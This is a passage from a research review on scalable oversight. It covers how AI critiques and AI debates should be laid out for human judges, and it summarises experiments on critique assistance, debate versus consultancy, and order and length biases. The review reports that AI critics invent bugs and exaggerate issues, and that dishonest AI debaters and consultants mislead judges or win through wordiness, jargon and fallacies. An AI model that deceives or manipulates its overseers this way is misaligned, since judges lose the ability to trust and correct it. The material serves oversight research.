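A critique also has to be matched with the part of the answer it concerns. In the 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people looked for flaws in summaries of long passages, and some of them had a list of model-written critiques. The software generated eight critiques, removed duplicates and sorted the rest by the model's estimate of how helpful each was, which people could see. Clicking a "use" button copied a critique into their answer, where they could edit it.

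Some of the summaries contained a planted flaw. People found the flaw 45% of the time with the list and 27% without. They took slightly longer with the list, mainly because they wrote more critiques. When they judged summaries written by a model, they found at least one flaw in 78% of them with the list and 54% without, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Nobody knew the correct rating, so the drop doesn't show that their ratings were more accurate overall.

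The person who had planted each flaw also checked whether the critiques were valid. The share of valid critiques barely changed, at about 71% when people had the list and 73% when they didn't. But people with the list submitted more critiques. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the percentages imply that invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39. A developer who uses these critiques to train a model would add mistaken critiques to the training data as well as useful ones.

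People edited only 15% of the critiques they took from the list. Perhaps most were already good, or accepting a critique was easier than checking it. If a list lets people copy critiques quickly, it may also need to let them open the relevant passage easily.

### Critiques attached to the exact passage

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues used a critic that attaches each comment to the lines of code it quotes. They had some experienced programmers start their reviews from a draft containing the critic's comments. The programmers often kept these comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own, so the draft strongly influenced which problems ended up in the final review.

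Programmers who started from the AI's draft wrote more thorough reviews than programmers working alone. Their reviews also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints, although fewer than the AI's unedited critiques did. They had evidently removed some false comments and left others in. One sample review shows why false comments are hard to catch. The critic correctly identified a security hole in a program meant to restrict access to files, then exaggerated the seriousness of other issues. A reader who had confirmed the first comment might reasonably have trusted the next.

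Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also include more invented ones. If each comment has an independent 20% chance of being false, a critique with two comments has a 36% chance of containing at least one false comment, and a critique with four has a 59% chance. The right length depends on whether it is worse to miss a real bug or to act on an invented one, and on how well the judge can tell real bugs from invented ones.

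McAleese and colleagues also tried the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic objected to an answer, a second reviewer agreed 24% of the time that it had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The critic clearly found some problems that the first reviewers had missed, but the 24% covers only answers it objected to, and about three-quarters of those objections did not substantially lower the rating.

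Finding more problems did not always help people choose the correct answer. In another experiment, programmers had 20 minutes to decide which one of two solutions to a difficult programming problem passed the tests, without running the code. Showing them a critique of each solution did not significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was too weak to find the bugs. If so, attaching its comments to the right lines could not have helped much. Critics have improved a great deal since then, so the result is poor evidence about how useful they are now.

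### Later trials with human judges

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people answered questions themselves, judged an AI's answers by critiquing them, or judged an AI's critiques by critiquing those. On maths questions from China's university entrance exam, one AI model answered 46.1% correctly. People were right 53.1% of the time when critiquing its answers and 56.3% of the time when critiquing its critiques.

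Judging critiques could also be faster. On questions from a Chinese test of English, with a larger model, people took 22.4 minutes to answer the questions themselves and 15.5 minutes to critique the AI's critiques. On the maths questions, also with the larger model, their average confidence rose from 2.19 to 3.63 as they moved up the levels. These results support the idea that checking an AI's help can be easier than doing the original task, but they don't show which way of displaying the help is best, because the task changed from one level to the next.

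*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small feasibility study in which four people rated a conference submission after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement might mean that the critique helped people notice the same real problems, or it might be anchoring, in which people stay close to the first opinion they see. The submission has no known correct score and there were only four ratings, so the study can't show which explanation is right. But developers who combine several judges' votes to cancel out individual mistakes should be wary, because a shared critique could lead all the judges to make the same mistake.

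The AI conference AAAI used AI reviews on a much larger scale in 2026. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) analyzed 5,834 survey responses and found that people preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Respondents also found the AI reviews too long and poor at showing which problems mattered most. The survey didn't measure whether the reviews led to better decisions, but the responses suggest that a judge may need help deciding which criticism to read first, as well as finding the passage it refers to.

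### In the text or in a list

None of these experiments isolates the effect of putting comments in the text instead of in a separate list. Saunders and colleagues compared people who had a list with people who had no help. McAleese and colleagues tied comments to quotations throughout, and the later trials changed other parts of the task. The choice between the two layouts therefore depends mostly on which flaws a judge is likely to face.

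Comments in the text should work well for flaws with a clear location, such as a wrong number or a faulty line of code, because the judge can read the objection next to the passage instead of searching for it. This should help most with long answers, where a judge reading a separate list of objections might have to go back and forth many times.

A comment about an omission is harder to place because the answer contains no words to attach it to. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, most of the model's critiques were about missing information. While developing their method, they tried asking people to highlight the part of the source that a summary had left out, and to highlight the summary only for errors in what it said. A judge's screen could similarly attach a comment about the missing comparison group to the hospital report.

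Other flaws depend on several passages. McAleese and colleagues note that real bugs can be spread across many lines and that they did not study such cases. Similarly, an argument can define a word one way at the start and another way at the end. A comment attached to only one of those definitions might lead the judge to check that definition alone and find nothing wrong.

A designer could combine the two approaches by listing the criticisms in order of importance and highlighting every relevant passage when the judge selects a criticism. The list could include omissions, and selecting a contradiction would highlight both conflicting passages. The order would still influence which criticisms get the most attention, so the designer would need to check whether judges overlook serious flaws near the bottom.

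## Presenting two opposing arguments

Anyone showing a judge two opposing arguments has to decide whether to place them side by side or one after the other, where to put their quotations, and whether to let the judge open the source. Researchers made these choices differently in seven trials with human judges. The first two found that reading the arguments did not help judges, while four of the five later ones found that debate helped. None of the seven varied the layout while keeping the text of the debate the same.

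### Two early trials with the story open

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) presented the two arguments side by side. Its questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Professional writers argued for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story.

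The judges were 194 online workers. They could read the story as well as the arguments, and clicking a quotation scrolled the story to that passage and highlighted it. After 90 seconds the story and arguments disappeared, and the judge had 30 more seconds to choose an answer. For comparison, the same workers answered other questions with only the story, or with the story and the quotations but no arguments.

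The paper gives accuracy separately for three groups of questions, which differ in how the experimenters picked the wrong answer.

| What the judge had | Accuracy, lowest to highest group |
|---|---|
| Story | 62.5% to 70.2% |
| Story and quotations | 72.3% to 74.0% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 67.7% to 71.7% |

The quotations helped, but adding the arguments did not help further and may have done slight harm. Distrust may partly explain this, since 21 of the 91 judges who answered a survey said they ignored the arguments because they found them misleading. Lack of time probably doesn't, since judges with the arguments typically answered after 57 seconds, and in a pilot, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave nearly the same accuracy.

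Judges also leaned towards the answer with more text behind it, even though they could see both arguments. Each extra quotation made them about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, and every ten extra words of argument added about 1 point.

The two arguments in this trial did not respond to each other, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had other writers add a rebuttal to each argument. The 16 judges, selected for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes to make a first judgment and up to five more to make a second after the rebuttals. They could consult the story throughout and could abstain.

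At first, the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile only for judges who were less than 60% sure. After the rebuttals, judges who had the arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, while judges who had only the quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The experimenters then raised the threshold to 75%, and judges abstained more often. Excluding abstentions, accuracy at the higher threshold was about 83% with or without the arguments. The arguments made no statistically significant difference under either threshold, and the rebuttals hardly changed the results.

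The arguments may have affected judges' confidence more than their accuracy. Under the first set of bonuses, judges who read the arguments were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right.

### Two trials with the story hidden

In the trial by Michael and colleagues, only the debaters could read the story, and the judge could question them with no time limit. Nineteen people, 12 of them from a university debating team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies.

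Judges' confidence matched their accuracy better in debates than in consultancies, but they were still overconfident when they were most certain. When they were at least 95% confident in an answer, they were right 88% of the time.

Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 supplied much less evidence than people did, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters.

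AI debaters did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used similar questions. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model picked the one it rated most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds, and each debater could write up to 150 words per round. The 21 judges, who had a week of training and then a week of selection, made 953 judgments. They were right 88% of the time with debates and 78% with consultancies. Judges scored 60% on a separate set of questions, which they answered without a transcript.

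Khan and colleagues also compared debates in which the judge could ask questions with debates that the judge only read as finished transcripts. Accuracy was the same in both formats. The researchers had expected questions to help, because a judge can use them to steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

Judges' confidence helped identify which verdicts to trust. When Khan and colleagues excluded verdicts on finished debates that judges gave with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the verdicts remained, and 94% of those were correct. If 88% of all the verdicts were correct, then about 77% of the excluded ones were. A developer could send the low-confidence cases to a second judge.

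### Why the early and later results differ

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why debate helped in their trial and not in the earlier ones. Judges could continue the debate until they were satisfied, they could ask questions, and they could not skim the story instead. The results from Khan and colleagues weaken the first two explanations, because judges did just as well with three-round transcripts that they could neither extend nor question. The third is still plausible. Hourly pay and training may also have made the judges read more carefully than online workers paid by the task.

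The trials also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who had both arguments with judges who already had both sides' quotations. Michael and colleagues compared presenting two sides with presenting one. These results could all be true if judges benefit mainly from seeing evidence for both answers and only a little from the prose around it.

Two findings from Khan and colleagues support this. In a survey partway through their study, 81% of the judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. The researchers also had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both. It was most accurate with only quotations and least accurate with only arguments, because a debater who does not have to quote can lie more easily. An AI judge may not react as a person would, but this agrees with Parrish and colleagues' result for human judges.

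If a screen has room for only part of each debater's case, the designer should probably show the quotations and collapse some of the argument. But a quotation can be hard to interpret on its own. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their human trial partly because people find a debate easier to read with them.

### Newer trials with factual claims

Story questions have the advantage that judges start with no opinion, whereas people judging an AI's factual claims often have one. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. Each judge rated a claim true or false, took part in a three-round debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, then rated the claim again. Judges could ask questions after each round. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies, lasting about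 11 minutes on average.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2%, then 70.1% | 61.4%, then 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2%, then 71.1% | 63.4%, then 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0%, then 69.0% | 59.3%, then 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points both among judges with mainstream views and among sceptical judges. Most of its advantage over consultancy came from the mainstream judges, whom consultancy made less accurate. Among sceptical judges, the 4.7-point difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy could be due to chance.

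Consultancy did badly because consultants could talk judges out of the right answer as well as into it. When a consultant argued against a judge's initial answer, 75% of judges who had started out wrong switched to the right answer, but 51% of those who had started out right switched to the wrong one. A debate also gives the judge a reason to keep a correct answer. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

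Rahman and colleagues also measured how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy, using the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the probability a judge gives and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so judges' stated confidence was only slightly more informative than a constant 50% after debate, and was misleading after consultancy. With both procedures, judges who were more than 80% sure were especially overconfident.

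Judges in these trials knew that an adviser might have been told to argue for a wrong answer. People ordinarily see answers from a system that is right most of the time. The first study by Recchia and colleagues is closer to ordinary use. Its 192 participants answered difficult questions with help from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. They knew it was usually but not always right. Half read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it freely, and the other half went straight to the conversation.

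Reading both arguments improved accuracy when GPT-4's own answer was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. Both can be true because GPT-4 was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. A 12-point gain on those questions, for example, would raise overall accuracy by 3 points, and a 4-point loss on the rest would cancel it. Si and colleagues found a similar trade-off with opposing explanations. Showing both sides is therefore most useful when the AI is fairly likely to be wrong, or when accepting a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

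The trial by Carro and colleagues used claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates. Each person judged only one, so nobody could learn from earlier cases. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

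Those figures are less decisive than they look. The trial split 507 people among five experiments, and the percentages fit groups of about 92 for debate and 80 for consultancy. With 92 judges, 57.6% means 53 were right. Guessing would get 46 right on average, and chance could explain a difference of seven. The judges also started below 50%, so if the debate had only made them abandon their beliefs and guess, their accuracy would still have risen by about 9 of the 16 points.

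With groups of this size, the final gap between debate (57.6%) and consultancy (48.8%) could also be due to chance. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that debate can weaken a mistaken belief, but less convincing evidence that it leads a single judge to the truth. Groups of judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when several judges voted and the experimenters weighted their votes.

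In a further experiment, judges read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this could again be chance, so it is still unclear whether following one debate helps people judge related claims.

### The judges' screens compared

The table below shows what judges saw in each trial. For the two trials by Parrish and colleagues, the comparison is with judges who had the story and quotations but no arguments.

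| Trial | How the arguments appeared | Source text, time and questions | Judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Side by side, each with its own quotations | Story open for 90 seconds; no questions | 194 | 68% to 72%; without arguments, 72% to 74% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Arguments first, rebuttals later, with quotations; the text does not state whether they were in columns | Story open, five minutes per judgment; no questions | 16 | 72%; without arguments, 75% (first set of bonuses) |
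| Michael and colleagues | One transcript with quotations marked in place, and a second panel listing them in story order | Story hidden; no time limit; questions allowed | 19 | 84%; consultancy, 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | One transcript with genuine quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow | Story hidden; no time limit stated; questions allowed in some sessions | 21 | 88%; consultancy, 78% |
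| Rahman and colleagues | Three rounds, with one debater, then the other, then the judge | Debaters cited reference sources; about 11 minutes per task; questions allowed | 68 | 70%; consultancy, 60% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Arguments for both answers, followed by a conversation with the AI | Questions allowed in the conversation | 192 | No overall advantage from the arguments |
| Carro and colleagues | Finished debate with three turns per debater, each of at most 100 words | No questions during the debate | 507 in five experiments | 58%; consultancy, 49% |

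These trials don't show whether columns are worse than a single transcript. The arguments had no measured benefit in the trial that definitely used columns, and accuracy was highest in the two that definitely used a single transcript. But the trials also differed in the judge's access to the story, the time limit, the training and the presence of rebuttals, any of which could account for the difference in results.

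The extra panel in the trial by Michael and colleagues has a similar problem. It was meant to help judges in long debates see how the quotations fitted together in the story, but it was part of the standard screen, so the results don't show whether judges would have done worse without it.

The order of a debate also makes a side-by-side layout less simple than it sounds. In the debates that Khan and colleagues generated, both debaters wrote each round at the same time. They made their cases in the first round, criticised each other in the second, and answered the criticism in the third. Two plain columns would look like this:

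| Round | First debater | Second debater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Admissions fell from 120 to 90" | The case that the programme did nothing |
| 2 | Criticism of the opponent's case | "The comparison group fell from 118 to 89" |
| 3 | Reply to the criticism | Reply to the criticism |

The two opening cases are next to each other, but the claim about admissions and the quotation that undermines it are in different rows. In a transcript, the second debater's opening and the first debater's next turn would separate them by up to 300 words. To put each claim beside its rebuttal, a designer would have to give each disputed point its own row and take the text from whichever rounds discuss it. That would follow the proximity compatibility principle more closely than either columns or a transcript, but none of these trials tested it. A person or a program would also have to decide which passages answer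 which.

### Why debate against consultancy is not a test of layout

Debate usually beats consultancy in these trials, but at least three things change along with the screen.

The largest change is in which evidence the judge sees. A consultant who argues that the hospital programme worked can leave out the comparison group. Rearranging the consultant's text can't supply the missing evidence, so the judge has to think to ask about it, whereas a debating opponent has a strong reason to bring it up. Michael and colleagues reviewed the human consultancies that judges got wrong and found that in 52% of them, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In the trial by Khan and colleagues, the figure was 74%.

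The number of speakers also changes what the judge can infer. In a consultancy, if the adviser offers no evidence for the other answer, the judge often can't tell whether none exists or the adviser is hiding it. In a debate, the judge knows that an opponent with access to the same story is looking for mistakes, so the opponent's failure to answer a claim is some evidence that it is true. Michael and colleagues suggest that this is why human debaters used fewer quotations per round than consultants and still helped judges more.

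Debates and consultancies also differ in how judges interact with them. On average, judges in that trial let consultancies run for 4 rounds and debates for 2.7, so they read different amounts of text. They also had to do more of the questioning themselves in a consultancy. Khan and colleagues removed this difference for some judges by giving them finished transcripts, in which GPT-4-Turbo had already asked the questions for the consultancies. Debate still outperformed consultancy, so the judge's own questions cannot explain all of its advantage, but the evidence and the number of speakers still differed.

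An experiment with AI judges shows how much content can matter even when the format is identical. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with double consultancy, in which two consultants argue for different answers without debating each other. When there is only one round, neither side can reply to the other, so the judge sees one argument for each answer in both cases.

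Before the models were trained, the judge was equally accurate with debates and consultancies. After training, it was more accurate with arguments from models trained to win debates than with those from models trained to persuade as consultants. Training changed what the models wrote, while the format stayed the same. People might respond differently, but the result is a good reason not to attribute an improvement to the layout when the text has also changed.

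None of the trials described here isolated the effect of layout, and neither did the Google DeepMind experiment with two opposing write-ups. Doing so would require two groups of judges to read the same debate in different layouts, with the same quotations and the same amount of time.

### How many mistakes a layout could prevent

Two of the teams that ran these trials examined why their judges went wrong, which gives a rough idea of how much a better layout might help. Some of the causes were unrelated to layout. In the trial by Khan and colleagues, the correct debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of the debates that judges got wrong. In the trial by Michael and colleagues, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the mistaken verdicts.

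A layout could more plausibly help a judge who overlooks something on the screen. Both teams recorded this kind of mistake as inattentiveness.

| Trial | Debates judged wrongly | Share of those involving inattentiveness | Share of all debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 16% | 38% | about 6% |
| Khan and colleagues | 12% | 25% | 3% |

If a new layout had prevented all of these mistakes, accuracy would have risen by at most about 6 points in one trial and 3 in the other. The gain would probably have been smaller, because one mistake can have several causes and a judge can overlook a sentence in any layout. A few other mistakes involved debates that even attentive judges would have found hard to follow, and a clearer layout might have helped with some of those.

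The layout might also influence when judges end a debate. Michael and colleagues found that in 25% of mistaken debate verdicts, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other. An empty space beside each unanswered claim might encourage judges to wait for a reply. Requiring a second round, as Michael and colleagues suggest, would be simpler and more reliable.

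These estimates come from short debates. A three-round debate in the trial by Khan and colleagues had at most 900 words, and the sessions in the other trial averaged about 1,000. A careful judge can read that much twice. If the text were ten times as long, or the judge had only a few minutes, more mistakes would probably come from overlooking a passage or failing to connect two passages, and layout would matter more. Michael and colleagues suggest that improving the interface could raise accuracy further, but they did not test this.

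## Keeping the arrangement from favouring one side

A layout can change which side judges choose without making them right more often. If judges tend to believe whoever speaks first, accuracy rises when the honest debater goes first and falls when the dishonest one does. A designer who doesn't know which debater is honest can't use this tendency to raise accuracy, and has to keep it from deciding cases. A side might also gain from speaking last, being on the left, having more text, or having its evidence in a connected order.

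### Speaking first or last

Courtroom experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it is better to present evidence first or last. Hogarth and Einhorn's 1992 model of how people revise their beliefs predicts that the latest evidence counts most in complex tasks, and their own experiments supported this. But in a simulated criminal trial, Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, found that mock jurors gave the most guilty verdicts when the strongest prosecution witnesses, and the strongest parts of their testimony, came first.

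In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate between two AI debaters about a detective story the judges had not read. One debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The paper, published in October 2026, gives results from Esther (Gefei) Liu's project on how presentation affects judges, which has a project page titled *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*.

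Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. In debates where the researchers had not manipulated either side's style, the figures were 75% and 32%.

The apparently strong advantage for the first speaker is a good reason to test for an order effect, but these figures are a poor estimate of its size. The experiment used only four stories, and each story always had the same speaking order. The culprit's accuser went first in two stories and second in the other two. The stories also differed in difficulty, with accuracy ranging from 29% to 72%. There are six ways to pick two stories out of four, so a random choice would put the culprit's accuser first in the two easiest stories one time in six.

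An AI judge showed the opposite preference. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates on 145 moral and other subjective questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In sequential debates, where the debaters take turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of AI models. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment measured only who won.

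The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that people and AI systems generally have opposite biases. But a designer who tests a screen with AI judges, which are cheaper and faster than people, could easily correct for the wrong bias.

### Simultaneous turns and swapped positions

The second speaker in a sequential debate may have two advantages. The judge reads that speaker's words last, and the speaker gets an extra chance to reply, with a final turn that the opponent can't answer. Rearranging the screen can remove only the advantage of being read last.

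Simultaneous turns remove the advantage in content because neither debater gets an extra reply. They also let experimenters swap the order of the two texts in a round without changing a word, since neither text answers the other. In a sequential debate, a swap would put replies before the arguments they answer, so the experimenters would have to run a new debate with the other side opening.

In their 2026 trial with human judges, Carro and colleagues used both remedies and made two versions of each of their 100 debates. They chose simultaneous turns because of the bias they had found in the AI judge.

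Swapping which side speaks first removes the effect of order from judges' average accuracy, but not from individual verdicts. Suppose judges would be right 70% of the time if order had no effect, and that speaking first makes a side 10 percentage points more likely to win. Judges will be right 80% of the time when the honest side speaks first and 60% when it speaks second. A trial that uses each order equally often will still give the correct average of 70%. In real use, though, someone whose case has the honest side second gets a verdict that is only 60% likely to be right.

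In a side-by-side layout, the designer would swap the columns instead. People who read from left to right probably start with the left column, which might then have whatever advantage a first speaker has. The trial by Liu and colleagues didn't test this. Its judges had to open the turns one at a time, in order, and could look back at earlier turns, but they never saw the two sides in columns.

### More text on one side

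Judges in the trial by Parrish and colleagues leaned slightly towards the side with more text, but the longer arguments may also have been better. Liu and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by making one side of a debate wordier and leaving the other side's text unchanged. The wordier side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect.

The wordier side gained about 11 percentage points (95% range −1 to 22). The experiment also tested jargon, logical fallacies, and repeated appeals to facts from the opening. Each moved verdicts by 7 to 9 points towards the side that used it. None of the four effects was statistically significant alone, but their average of 8.6 points was (p = 0.002).

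The measured effect of length is probably too large, for two reasons. The wordier version included an extra supporting reason, and the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI models towards the rewritten side and moved none away. The result therefore shows what a debater could gain by looking for wording that works, which is a realistic worry if training rewards debaters for winning.

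Telling judges to watch for such tricks may not make them more accurate. The 30% who correctly named the manipulated side were less likely than other judges to choose it (48% against 63%), but they were right about the culprit about as often (52% against 51%). The manipulation helped the honest side as often as the dishonest one, so distrusting it also led judges to get some verdicts wrong that they would otherwise have got right. Even judges who gave the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time.

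Under a shared limit of 150 words, one debater may use all 150 and the other only 60. The designer can keep the lengths closer by asking for a narrow range instead, such as 90 to 110 words, and can also give both sides the same number of quotations.

### Evidence in story order

Two cases of equal length can still differ in how easy they are to follow. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, tested this with a real murder case. (Nancy Pennington is not the Pennington of the 1982 experiment.) They had 130 students listen to a recorded summary with 50 sentences of prosecution evidence followed by 50 of defence evidence, then choose between murder and not guilty.

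Each side's sentences came in one of two orders. Story order followed the events as they would have happened. Witness order followed the original trial, in which each witness supplied scattered pieces of what happened. The table shows how many students chose guilty.

| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

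Reordering the same sentences moved the share of guilty verdicts from 31% to 78%. When both sides' evidence was in the same kind of order, the share was about 60%, regardless of which kind was used. OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) reports the same 31% and 78% in its summary of Pennington and Hastie's better-known 1988 article.

Pennington and Hastie explain the result by proposing that jurors turn the evidence into a story about what caused what, then pick the verdict that fits the story best. Jurors can more easily build one side's story when its evidence arrives in order. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington add that a consistent and plausible story can lead jurors to give too little weight to its sources' credibility.

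The experiment could not measure accuracy, because nobody knew the correct verdict, but confidence was highest when both sides' evidence came in story order. This layout might therefore make judges more confident in their verdicts without making the verdicts more accurate.

The effect is probably smaller on a screen, because a judge can reread the text and work out the order of events, whereas the students heard each sentence only once. Also, many debates are about whether a calculation or a piece of code is right, so they have no sequence of events to reconstruct.

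Story order complicates giving each disputed point its own row, with a claim on one side and its rebuttal on the other. If the rows follow the AI's argument, the AI's column reads as a connected account and the opponent's as a series of interruptions. In the hospital example, the AI's column might run from the launch of the programme to the fall in admissions. The opponent's account, that admissions were falling everywhere and the programme made no difference, would be split across the rows. A designer could put a short statement of each side's whole case above the rows, or let the two sides take turns choosing the next point.

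### Tables of evidence for and against

A table can separate the evidence from both arguments. Each item appears once, and its position shows which answer it supports. Of the ways to arrange written evidence, a table is the closest to the object displays used for dials, because the judge can see at a glance when one answer has almost nothing against it.

Cook and Smallman (2008), in *Human Factors of the Confirmation Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, studied confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, in 27 naval trainee analysts and reservists. The participants assessed evidence about a hypothesis, selected some of it and ranked it by importance. Each case had equal amounts of supporting and conflicting evidence, presented either as text or in a graphical layout that showed how far each item supported the hypothesis.

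People selected too much supporting evidence with both displays, but the graphical layout made their selections more balanced. Some bias remained, because they still tended to rank the most supportive evidence as the most important. The experiment measured how balanced people's selections were, not whether their conclusions were correct, and a balanced selection is a mistake when the evidence favours one side.

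Intelligence agencies have a more formal method, called the analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the CIA, designed it to counter confirmation bias. The analyst draws a grid with a column for each explanation and a row for each item of evidence, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The explanation with the fewest inconsistencies wins, after allowing for how credible each item is. Applied to the hospital example, the grid looks like this:

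| Evidence | The programme cut admissions | Admissions would have fallen anyway |
|---|---|---|
| "admissions fell from 120 to 90" | Consistent | Consistent |
| "the comparison group fell from 118 to 89" | Inconsistent | Consistent |

The grid makes it obvious that the AI's quotation fits both explanations and so doesn't favour either. But counting rows is risky, because a debater who knew the scoring rule could win by splitting evidence into smaller pieces. If the opponent split the second quotation into "fell by 29" and "fell by 24.6%", the programme would have two inconsistencies instead of one, although the judge would have learned nothing new.

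Trials of the method have been mostly disappointing:

- Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, gave professionals a complex case, and half of them had worked in intelligence analysis. The method reduced confirmation bias only among those who had not.
- Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 analysts to use the method or work as they liked on a case with four explanations and 12 items of evidence. Those using the method were no more accurate and were less consistent in how they reached their judgments.
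- Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, analysed the probabilities from that same experiment. Analysts using the method gave slightly less accurate probabilities, which also fitted together less well. For example, the chances of four competing explanations should add up to 100%.
- Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, taught either the method or general facts about bias to 191 law students. Both groups mostly looked for evidence that could clear the suspect, and they ended up equally sure of the suspect's guilt.
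- Whitesmith found in 2019 that the method reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people read the evidence.

These results are for a whole method, and most give little evidence about the table itself. In the experiment by Dhami and colleagues, 80% of the analysts who were free to work as they liked drew a similar grid. The trial therefore mainly compared people who had learned the scoring rule with people who had not. Only about a third of the law students trained in the method reported using the grid.

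One experiment varied the layout while keeping the information the same. In it, 161 university staff and students received 12 items of evidence about two explanations, with each item already marked as consistent or inconsistent. Some saw the standard grid, with a column for each explanation, some saw a grid with a row for each explanation, and some read a paragraph about each explanation. The researchers chose the evidence so that people who counted only supporting items would pick one explanation, and people who also counted conflicting items would pick the other.

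Most people with the standard grid or the paragraphs picked the explanation with more support. Most people with the sideways grid picked the other one, and the difference between layouts was statistically significant (p = 0.009). The researchers suggest that an explanation is easier to weigh up when all the evidence on it runs along one line. The layouts did not differ in how well people accounted for the evidence's credibility.

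This is unusually direct evidence that layout can change a conclusion, but it comes from a single experiment with ready-made labels. The standard grid may also be less of a problem for trained people. When the same researchers gave it to 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets, two-thirds weighed both kinds of evidence. A designer who wants a table should try it both ways round before choosing, and leave out the running total.

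### Equal space for unequal cases

Equal columns can mislead judges by making a weak case look as strong as a good one. Judges are right to start from even odds in a trial where the experimenters make each answer equally likely to be correct, but in ordinary use an AI may be right much more often than not.

Suppose an AI is right on 95% of questions of a certain kind, and a second system argues against every answer. In one debate, the evidence presented is twice as likely if the AI is wrong as if it is right. The odds that the AI is right fall from 19:1 to 9.5:1, still a probability of about 90%. A judge who takes the equal columns to mean even odds would start at 1:1, end at 1:2, and put the probability at 33%.

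Giving more space to the stronger case would require knowing in advance which case is stronger, which is what the debate is meant to determine. Giving the AI more space because it is usually right would also leave the least room for the objection in the 5% of cases where the AI is wrong and the judge most needs to see it.

The designer can instead give both sides equal space and state the AI's record in words. Telling the judge that the AI is right on about 95% of such questions gives them the correct starting point without shortening the opponent's case. This might also encourage over-reliance, as verdicts and confidence scores can, so it needs testing like any other content.

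A side given equal space also shouldn't have to fill it. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) describes an experiment by McKenzie, Lee and Chen in which a weak prosecution case won more guilty verdicts when the defence offered a weak story than when it offered none. The opponent in the hospital example has one good objection, which takes only a sentence to make. Adding poor ones to match the length of the AI's column could make the whole case less convincing. This conflicts with the advice to equalise length, and the better compromise is probably to shorten the longer case.

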